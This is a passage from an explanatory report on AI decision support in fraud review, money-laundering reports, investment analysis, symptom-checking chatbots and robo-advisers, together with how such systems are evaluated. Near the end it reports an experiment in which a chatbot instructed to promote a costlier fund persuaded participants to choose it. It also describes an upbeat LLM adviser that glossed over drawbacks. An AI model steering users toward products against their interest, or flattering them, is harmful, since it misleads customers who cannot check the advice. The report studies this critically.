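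The analyst sees the addresses, the items, the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the sale, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. An ordinary review takes about a minute, while an escalation takes about ten and usually leads to the right answer.

This is a form of deferral, but the number of staff limits how many cases the model can pass on. Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 orders a day and has three analysts who can each review 300. The retailer then has to set the thresholds so that about 900 orders fall between them. If one analyst is ill, the other two can review only 600, even though the orders are no safer or riskier than before. The retailer has to clear or block the other 300 automatically, ask the remaining analysts to work faster, or let genuine customers wait.

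### What does each mistake cost?

Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the costs of wrong decisions from the retailer's data and conversations with its analysts. A missed fraud costs about three times the value of the order, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and may attract penalties from card processors and more fraud. Blocking a genuine order costs about 0.8 times its value, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, which is worth three times the order (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).

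If nobody reviews an order and its probability of fraud is *p*, blocking it is cheaper when

3*p* > 0.8(1 − *p*),

which is when *p* is above 21%. The value of the order cancels out of this rule, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to review. At most, a review can save the expected cost of the better automatic decision. For a £50 order with a 20% chance of fraud, that is £30. For a £2,000 order with a 5% chance, it is £300. A queue based only on the score would send the £50 order to an analyst and might clear the £2,000 one.

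### Did scores and explanations help fraud analysts?

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three professional analysts on this retailer's transactions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation showed the six largest feature weights, calculated with SHAP or a similar method (LIME or TreeInterpreter). Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using transactions that were new to each of them.

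| | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, repeat | Time, repeat | Revenue lost, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 9.7–11.6% |

In 2021, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate. They were most accurate without it and did about as well as a coin toss with it. Adding explanations appeared to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

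In the repeat, the score improved accuracy and saved 28 seconds per transaction. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of cases, and because each was counted as ten minutes, this accounted for about 22 of those seconds. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and two of the three explanation methods made analysts significantly slower than the score alone.

The repeat also included sham explanations, built from random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts rated these poorly but performed about as well with them as with the real ones. The real explanations made analysts more confident without improving their decisions. Analysts who saw them said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

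### Why did the conclusion change?

Jesus and colleagues selected transactions so that half were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the queue's real fraud rate of 15%. The difference matters because analysts approve most transactions, a habit that leads to more errors when half the sample is fraudulent than when fraud is uncommon.

The 2021 results depend partly on the share of fraud in the sample. If the analysts had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy would then have been higher with explanations than with data alone, instead of lower. It would still have been lowest with the score, so the share of fraud does not fully explain the results. Chance may explain some of the rest, since the drop in accuracy with the score was significant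 only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this job. In the repeat, approving every transaction would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts did under any condition. But it would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, assuming fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value. The repeat therefore measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions, including customers' expected future purchases.

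By that measure, the score made no significant difference. With it, analysts wrongly rejected 12% of genuine orders instead of 19%, but they still missed about half of the fraud, which is the more expensive mistake. The model had also already used the score to select these uncertain cases, so knowing that an order scored 540 rather than 580 added little.

Even the repeat had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. They also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they would get at work. The repeat's findings are stronger evidence about these lists of features than about explanations in general. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, along with a record of how accurate similar explanations had been.

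### Which analyst should get which case?

A queue could also send each case to the analyst most likely to decide it correctly. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for testing this on applications to open bank accounts. The applications are artificial, generated from anonymised real ones, and the 50 analysts who decide on them are simulated. Each analyst has different habits. For example, some rely heavily on the model's score, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

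The assignment software learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to reject a genuine applicant or miss a fraud. It weights these probabilities by the cost of each error to calculate the expected loss from giving each case to each analyst. In this invented example, each analyst has time for one case.

| Expected loss | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 9 |

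A greedy method takes the cases in order and gives each to the best analyst still available. Case 1 goes to A, so case 2 goes to B, and the total loss is 11. Assigning both cases together gives case 1 to B and case 2 to A, for a total loss of 4. Alves and colleagues tested both methods with different daily workloads and with up to half the team absent.

Neither learned method beat random assignment when the team had a mixture of habits. The model alone had a total loss of 918. Sending cases to random analysts cut this to around 755, and the two learned methods cut it to between 765 and 790. Fraud is rare, so the software had few examples of analysts catching or missing it. The method that considered all the cases together beat random assignment when every analyst had simpler, more predictable habits.

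The gain from human review in this simulation depends on error rates the researchers chose, so it isn't evidence of how good real analysts are. The difficulty of learning who is good at what is more likely to carry over to real banks, because the software had only one analyst's decision on each past case, as it would in a real bank. Many earlier methods need every analyst to have judged every case.

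The best assignment also depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which varies between businesses. Alves and colleagues counted a missed fraud as about 19 times as bad as a wrongly rejected application, compared with 3.75 times at the online retailer. They derived their ratio from a decision to let the model reject 5% of genuine applicants, not from measured losses. A wrongly rejected applicant may be left without a bank account, and the bank's own figures could easily leave out that harm.

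### Can an LLM draft a suspicious activity report?

Money-laundering investigations also begin with alerts from a monitoring system, and they often end with the bank reporting its suspicion to the authorities in a suspicious activity report (SAR). The National Crime Agency's *Submitting a SAR* (2025) explains that Britain's financial intelligence unit receives over 850,000 reports a year and cannot give specific feedback on each one. A money-laundering investigator may never learn whether a suspicion was right, whereas a retailer finds out about a missed fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge.

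The agency asks for a concise, chronological account in plain English of who was involved, what happened and why it is suspicious. LLMs are well suited to turning scattered records into such an account. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators rated drafts from a system of LLM agents 70% complete on average and estimated the time saved at 61%. Both figures are the investigators' own ratings and do not come from comparing reports written with and without the system.

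*FlowShield* (2026) describes a system that traces laundered cryptocurrency and generates reports with a diagram, a summary and a list of red flags. Three experts gave 50 of its reports average scores above 8.5 out of 10 for correctness, explainability and convincingness. But a convincing report could make an investigator less likely to look for innocent explanations, such as a market stall that accounts for a trader's frequent cash deposits.

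Ratings of finished drafts cannot show whether investigators would notice a false statement or a missing innocent explanation. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) argues that evaluations should cover automation bias, faithfulness to the evidence and usefulness to analysts, as well as accuracy. One system it reviews, for credit-card fraud, was tested on 500 investigations, but the evaluation did not measure calibration or resistance to deliberate deception. The second omission is serious because criminals have a strong incentive to plant misleading evidence.

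Authorities also worry about the number of reports. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it* describes meetings in which the regulator, Austrac, urged banks to use AI more carefully. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want "low-quality" computer-generated reports full of data but with little intelligence value. In the United States, Undersecretary Hurley expressed a similar concern about reports in general. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), he said that reports should give law enforcement the most useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise".

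Faster drafting could lead banks to file even more unnecessary reports. In Britain, failing to file a required report can carry a prison sentence of up to five years, while filing an unnecessary one mainly takes up staff time. If an LLM cuts that time from two hours to ten minutes, the bank has less reason to drop a weak case, and the police have to separate the weak cases from the strong ones instead.

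As a safeguard, investigators could state their suspicion before they see the AI's draft. The National Crime Agency already asks reporters for a summary of one or two sentences, and tells them to explain their own suspicion rather than "inherit" it from a police enquiry. The same principle would suit AI drafts. The investigator could write the summary, and the LLM could then add the dates, accounts and amounts, each linked to the bank's records.

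### Do investment analysts forecast better with AI?

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an "AI analyst" built before LLMs were common in finance and trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. The AI predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. It did better when information was clear but plentiful. People did better when the job required knowledge of how an institution works, for example when analyzing companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents.

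The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's data. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), a summary written before the paper was published, this combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts and outperformed the AI alone in most years. It also made fewer extreme errors. But it was the model, not the analysts, that combined the forecasts with the AI's data, much like the formula that merged radiologists' judgements with an AI's. The result shows that analysts' forecasts contain information missing from the AI's data, but it doesn't show that analysts would forecast better if they saw the AI's answer.

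More recent tests of LLMs working alone also suggest that analysts are still useful. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) graded investment reports on a scale from 1 to 4. Reports from one firm's professional analysts scored 3.73 for depth, while the best AI research agent, Gemini, averaged 2.31 overall. Gemini did better than the professionals at setting out its assumptions. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found that four LLMs made recurring mistakes in their stock recommendations, such as relying on outdated or invented information. The models' forecasts were more accurate when based on official company filings. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

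Most of the evidence on professionals who use LLMs comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who has access. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied the December 2023 launch of an LLM assistant by FactSet, a company that sells financial data. The study compared reports that cited FactSet with those that did not, before and after the launch, using 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered.

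After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods than would otherwise have been expected. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same companies.

The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. The reports contained more conflicting signals, which take time to reconcile. When the researchers gave the same information to a machine-learning model, its forecasts did not get worse. The information was apparently still useful, but busy analysts could not use it well.

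The main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not who had used the assistant. The share of reports citing FactSet also roughly doubled, so the mix of analysts citing it may have changed in ways the statistical controls missed.

Other studies, by contrast, link AI use to better forecasts. Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, in *AI-powered Analysts*, found more accurate earnings forecasts at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully, partly because AI reduced the effects of fatigue and excessive optimism. These brokerages may also differ in other ways, such as having better staff. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, where such differences matter less because analysts did not choose the ban. During the ban, Italian analysts issued fewer and less accurate forecasts than foreign analysts covering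 the same companies.

These findings are compatible if the effect of AI depends on whether it reduces or increases how much an analyst has to read. Xue and colleagues point out that people mainly use general chatbots for routine tasks such as summarising, whereas FactSet's assistant can also supply more data. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a study by Kim and colleagues that fits this explanation. AI summaries of earnings calls improved forecasts by 18% for financially sophisticated participants and 7% for others, compared with the full transcripts.

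A chatbot can also make people overconfident. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price, then had them consult either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. But the study used only one share, so whether more optimism helped or hurt the forecasts depended on how that share's price happened to move.

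For analysts who already have more material than they can weigh, Xue and colleagues recommend tools that rank the evidence and reconcile conflicts instead of returning more. They also suggest limiting how many companies an analyst covers at once.

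## What changes when the user is a patient or a customer?

Patients and customers often don't know which facts to give an AI, whether its answer is right or what it should have asked. In a large British trial, people who used chatbots to judge symptoms did no better than people who didn't use chatbots, although the chatbots did much better alone. Financial chatbots can give sound advice, but customers are poor at noticing when the advice is bad.

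Someone with a sudden, severe headache might not mention a stiff neck because they don't know it matters. A doctor would ask, but if a chatbot doesn't and blames stress, the user has no obvious reason to doubt the answer. A finance professor argues in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* that obvious mistakes are safer than fluent ones, because they prompt people to get help sooner.

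Designs for lay users differ in who leads the conversation and whether a professional sees the result.

| Design | Who leads | Does a professional see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | The user | Only if the user contacts one |
| Chatbot interview before an appointment | The software | Yes, the doctor reads a report |
| Robo-adviser | The software, with a fixed questionnaire | Sometimes |
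| Experimental LLM investment adviser | The software at first, then the user | No |

### The Oxford trial: judging symptoms with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

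In late 2024, 1,298 adults in Britain imagined they were the patient in one or two medical scenarios. They chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
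|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Chatbot users chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read across the three models, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

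Users then did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

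Better communication would not have solved the whole problem, since the models alone chose the right response only 56% of the time. Current models are much stronger and may ask better questions, but this trial can't show how much that helps. The participants were also not ill. Real patients can answer questions about symptoms that a written scenario leaves out, although they may be frightened or in pain.

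Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Testing a chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have missed much of the problem.

### PreA: the chatbot asks and a specialist reads

PreA, an LLM chatbot for hospital outpatients, asks the questions itself. Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested it at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information about them.

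Patients answered PreA's questions by voice or text, which took about three and a half minutes. PreA then wrote a report containing the patient's history, suggested tests, and one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. The specialist read the report just before the consultation.

The trial analysed 2,069 patients of 111 specialists, randomly assigned to use PreA alone (691), use it with help from staff (689) or go without it (689). Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes for those without it. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, leaving a net saving of roughly a minute per patient. Help from staff made no significant difference.

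Patients who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without it. Doctors rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 in the control group. But the control group's reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been an improvement.

A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis before meeting the patient could anchor on it. To look for signs of this, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes doctors wrote with PreA from those written without it. The classifier did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's content.

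That conclusion seems too strong. A doctor who accepts a wrong but common diagnosis writes a note that looks like many others, so a comparison of whole groups of notes could easily miss the error. In a separate analysis, doctors' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in less than 6%. Doctors recorded no diagnosis in the remaining cases, so the diagnoses they recorded matched PreA's more than 90% of the time. They may have matched because PreA was usually right or because doctors followed it. The trial did not measure whether the diagnoses were correct or whether patients recovered.

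Before the trial, PreA's developers tried training the model further on recordings of 515 local consultations, many of them short. In tests with simulated patients, this version skipped questions that guidelines recommend. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest tests in 39%. Training a model on busy doctors' consultations can therefore reproduce their omissions, which patients are unlikely to notice.

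The Oxford and PreA trials measured different outcomes, so they don't show that a chatbot-led interview produces more accurate decisions. But PreA's patients did not have to know which symptoms to mention or choose between diagnoses, both of which Oxford's participants found hard.

### How does a robo-adviser turn answers into a portfolio?

Robo-advisers are online services that give automated investment advice. They typically ask about the customer's income, job security, willingness to take risks and when they will need the money. Some questions measure risk tolerance (how much loss the customer is willing to accept) and others measure risk capacity (how much they can afford to lose). The software uses the answers to place the customer in a category with a standard portfolio. For example, a cautious customer who needs the money in three years might get 20% shares and 80% bonds, while one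 who is comfortable with risk and won't need the money for 30 years might get 90% shares.

A robo-adviser's fixed questions make it harder for a customer to leave out a basic fact, but they can miss other important facts. D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) note in *Robo-Advising* that these services typically ignore future expenses such as a child's college fees. CFA Institute (2019) reports that some services ask questions that don't affect the advice.

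D'Acunto and Rossi distinguish robo-advisers in the strict sense, which propose trades for the customer to approve, from "robo-managers", which trade on their own once the customer has approved a plan. The American services Betterment and Wealthfront work mostly as robo-managers. This is closer to delegation than to decision support, because the customer makes few decisions after answering the questionnaire.

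An early study looked at the first kind. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, followed clients of an Indian brokerage that introduced a portfolio tool in 2015. The tool loaded a client's existing shares and searched for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is

(expected return − return on a safe asset) / volatility.

Volatility measures how much the portfolio's value swings. The client could then make all the recommended trades with one click.

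A simple formula shows who should benefit from such a tool. If a portfolio is split equally among *n* shares, each with volatility *σ*, and every pair has correlation *ρ*, then

portfolio volatility = *σ* √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*).

With *σ* = 30% and *ρ* = 0.2, volatility is 30% with one share, 23% with two, 16% with ten and 15% with twenty. Someone with two shares has much more to gain from diversifying than someone with ten.

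The results broadly fit this pattern. Clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who had held more than ten traded more and paid higher fees, but their average returns did not improve. Clients overall also became less prone to habits such as selling stocks that had risen while keeping those that had fallen.

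Most of these findings come from comparing the same clients before and after they used the tool, so other changes in their lives or plans could explain some of the improvement. In a 2018 working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues also compared clients who tried the tool during a promotional phone call with clients who missed the call. Among clients with few shares, those who tried the tool still diversified more, but this comparison showed no reduction in volatility. Clients who used the tool tended to already hold more shares than those who didn't, so the people with the most to gain were less likely to try it.

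### A friendlier adviser with worse advice

An LLM can ask follow-up questions and explain unfamiliar terms, which a fixed questionnaire can't. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and long outdated model. Sixty participants each played an investor described in a short story. The LLM interviewed them about their preferences, then discussed four companies with them, which they ranked as investments.

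The LLM identified 70% of the investors' preferences, while a human expert identified 85%. It did about as well as the expert for an investor seeking growth, but much worse for one who liked risky, undervalued companies (53% compared with the expert's 89%). Some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" stocks or contradicted themselves. The LLM also sometimes made up preferences.

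The researchers then compared participants' rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The correlation averaged 0.11 when the LLM had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it used the interview. When the LLM had captured more than half of the preferences correctly, the correlation was 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, which was worse than when the LLM had no information. Participants rated the personalised adviser higher for providing information, but about the same for trustworthiness and how well it understood them.

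Takayanagi and colleagues also gave the LLM two personalities. The extroverted version used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one was more balanced.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use it (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |

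Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, even though it seemed to give worse guidance. Among those whose preferences both versions had mostly identified, emotional trust was also higher for the extroverted one. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract reports that it was higher. The gap in ranking quality is uncertain because the comparison included only 31 people.

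### Is chatbot advice about money any good?

According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), 40% of 4,000 Americans surveyed by J.D. Power had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. More than a third of these users said it had helped them make smarter decisions, but the experiment with two personalities suggests that such opinions are weak evidence of the advice's quality.

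Direct tests of the advice are fairly encouraging. In *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 Americans wrote prompts asking for help with saving and investing. The researchers gave these to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen if people followed its advice throughout their lives. In the simulation, nearly everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and most invested in diversified funds instead of individual shares or cryptocurrency. Two other models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

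Ordinary users' prompts hurt the advice less here than in the Oxford trial, perhaps because "save more and diversify" is good advice for most people, whereas one missing symptom can change a diagnosis. The LLM did worse when it needed to adapt its advice to a person's circumstances. For example, it recommended sharp cuts in spending after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them.

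The prompts still affected the results. Simulated wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with prompts written by men, by people with more financial knowledge or by people who had used AI for financial guidance before. GPT-5.2 recommended larger investments in diversified share funds to men than to women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third remained when the prompts were identical except for the stated gender.

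The simulation assumes that people follow the advice and that the chatbot has no reason to mislead them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when the chatbot is told to promote a particular product. Participants chose how much to invest each period, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests *x* units each period, the final value is proportional to

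(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee).

For 100 units, this gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B, so B is better regardless of how the index performs. For 50 units, it gives 43.7 for A and 42.7 for B, so A is better. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
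| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person paid to promote a fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser paid to promote a fund | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, could identify the better fund 99% of the time when asked to, so the harm came from its instructions rather than an inability to tell which fund was better. Participants using the bank's chatbot were warned that the bank could profit from their choice, but they did not know which fund it would profit from. The warning did not make the chatbot significantly less persuasive.

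The chatbot's promotion also swayed participants who would usually have chosen well alone. Among those who invested enough for B to be better, 88% chose B without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted A. The stakes were small, and people might check more carefully before investing their life savings. But the experiment shows that a company could easily make a helpful adviser harmful without customers noticing.

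### Designing for people who can't check the answer

If users can't reliably judge the advice, the software has to do more of the checking. One approach is to combine a questionnaire's fixed list of questions with an LLM's ability to explain and ask follow-up questions. A financial chatbot could ask, "Would you sell if your £10,000 fell to £7,000?" instead of asking for a risk preference, and withhold advice until it had collected details of debts and upcoming expenses. It could then show the customer a summary to correct. Takayanagi and colleagues also suggest detecting contradictions, which would help when an investor's stated preferences can't all be met.

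Better information should also improve the advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues used a structured prompt with full financial details and an explicit request for lifetime planning, GPT-5.2 gave better advice on keeping spending steady and relied less on rules of thumb. Most customers would not write such a prompt, but software could build it from their answers to questions.

The chatbot also needs a clear purpose. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) found in three experiments that LLMs designed to correct financial misconceptions could do so with lasting effect. LLMs told only to discuss a misconception worked no better than having people reflect by themselves, and undirected conversations could strengthen the mistaken belief. Explanations pitched below a person's level of knowledge were less convincing, so chatbots should not simplify them for every user.

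Designers can reduce the harm from a mistake by limiting what the system or its user can do. Some robo-advisers let customers take more or less risk only within a set range. A bank could stop its chatbot from recommending a fund when the bank sells a cheaper equivalent. Greubel and colleagues' results suggest that this would protect customers better than a notice about the bank's interests. A medical chatbot could collect a history for a doctor without offering the patient a list of diagnoses to choose from.

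Some cases still need a person. Hybrid robo-advisers, for example, have human advisers who are available when customers sign up or have important questions, and who discourage panic selling when markets fall. But customers may not ask for an adviser when they need one, just as clinicians at Penda Health often skipped the advice button. The software should therefore also detect warning signs, such as chest pain or a request to withdraw an entire pension, and automatically transfer the user, along with the conversation, to a professional.

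## How are these designs tested, and what do the tests miss?

Researchers test AI decision support in stages, from checking a model's accuracy on past cases to running randomised trials and monitoring the system in daily use. Most published trials are short experiments on written or recorded cases. They show how people respond to an AI's advice over a few dozen decisions, but reveal little about what happens to patients and borrowers, or how people use the software once it is familiar.

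### From past cases to daily use

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | The AI answers past cases alone | How often it is right on those cases | What people do with its answers |
| Vignette study | People decide written or recorded cases | Whether a design changes their decisions | Whether they would decide the same way at work |
| Silent running | The AI processes live cases, but the staff handling them don't see its output | Its accuracy on current cases and how many alerts it would produce | How staff would respond |
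| Early live study | A small group uses the AI at work | Whether it fits the job, and any common safety problems | Rare harms and small benefits |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with the AI | Its average effect on the outcomes measured | Effects at other sites or after the trial |
| Monitoring after release | The organisation tracks use, errors and outcomes | Changes over time and rare harms | Whether the AI caused them |

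*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. About 75% used laboratory tasks or vignettes, and the rest took place in real settings. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28.

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes something close to silent running at a hospital in Riyadh. A doctor triaged each patient as usual, then a research assistant entered the same information into ChatGPT and recorded its answer. If the two disagreed, a consultant judged the case without seeing either answer. Patients were safe from the AI's mistakes because its answer came after the doctor's. But the consultant reviewed only the cases where they disagreed, so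 the study could not detect mistakes that the doctor and the AI shared.

Early live studies are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. A pilot with 300 patients and no injuries is therefore compatible with a true rate of one injury per 100 patients.

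Once an AI tool is in use, hospitals often rely on staff to report problems with it. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) describes an LLM assistant that clinicians kept using after its pilot, though they sent less feedback about it. A hospital that counted complaints might have concluded that the assistant had improved. Griot et al. recommend adding automated monitoring.

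### What should a study report?

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (DECIDE-AI), by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), sets out what researchers should report about early live studies of medical AI. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, covers who will use the AI, where it fits into a patient's care and what current practice is. Suggested contents for the summary include the number of users as well as patients, the main safety measures and any study of how people used the system.

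For randomised trials, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) added 14 items to the standard reporting checklist in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, known as CONSORT-AI. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, what expertise its users needed, and how its output contributed to decisions. For example, if a skin cancer detector gives a percentage, the report should say whether doctors were supposed to remove a lesion at 80% and whether they did. Researchers should also describe any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why they did none.

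Tests can also overstate accuracy by excluding cases with poor or missing data. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of clear scans and 70% of blurred ones. A trial that excludes blurred scans will measure 95% accuracy, but a clinic where a fifth of scans are blurred will get only 90%. Readers can allow for this if the researchers report which scans they excluded.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that reports of 65 AI trials included a median of 90% of the items on the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. However, the reports often left out the algorithm's version, which a hospital needs to know to tell whether a result applies to the product it is about to buy.

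These guidelines improve how a study is described but don't necessarily improve its design. A trial report could satisfy every item even if the trial only compared doctors using AI with doctors working alone, which wouldn't show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

### Person alone, AI alone, or both?

A human-AI combination achieves human augmentation when it outperforms the person alone, and human-AI synergy when it also outperforms the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks.

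| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people in both tasks, but only the bird task showed people and the AI doing better together than either did alone. For the hotel reviews, the AI alone would have been more accurate than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

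Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

(average score with AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how the combination compared with the better of the two.

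Most of those experiments predate the wide use of LLMs. The same researchers have since built a successor that AI agents update as new studies appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers only generative AI, and by October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

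Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The other experiments can show that people do better with AI, but not whether they do better than the AI would alone. The 2026 analysis linked dividing the work between people and AI to better results, although the studies differed in many other ways. AI agents extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

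Averages across so many tasks are a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. The comparison with the better performer also sets the bar slightly too high, because researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, and some scored well by luck. An organisation that has to keep a person in charge, for legal or safety reasons, may mainly want to know whether the AI helps that person.

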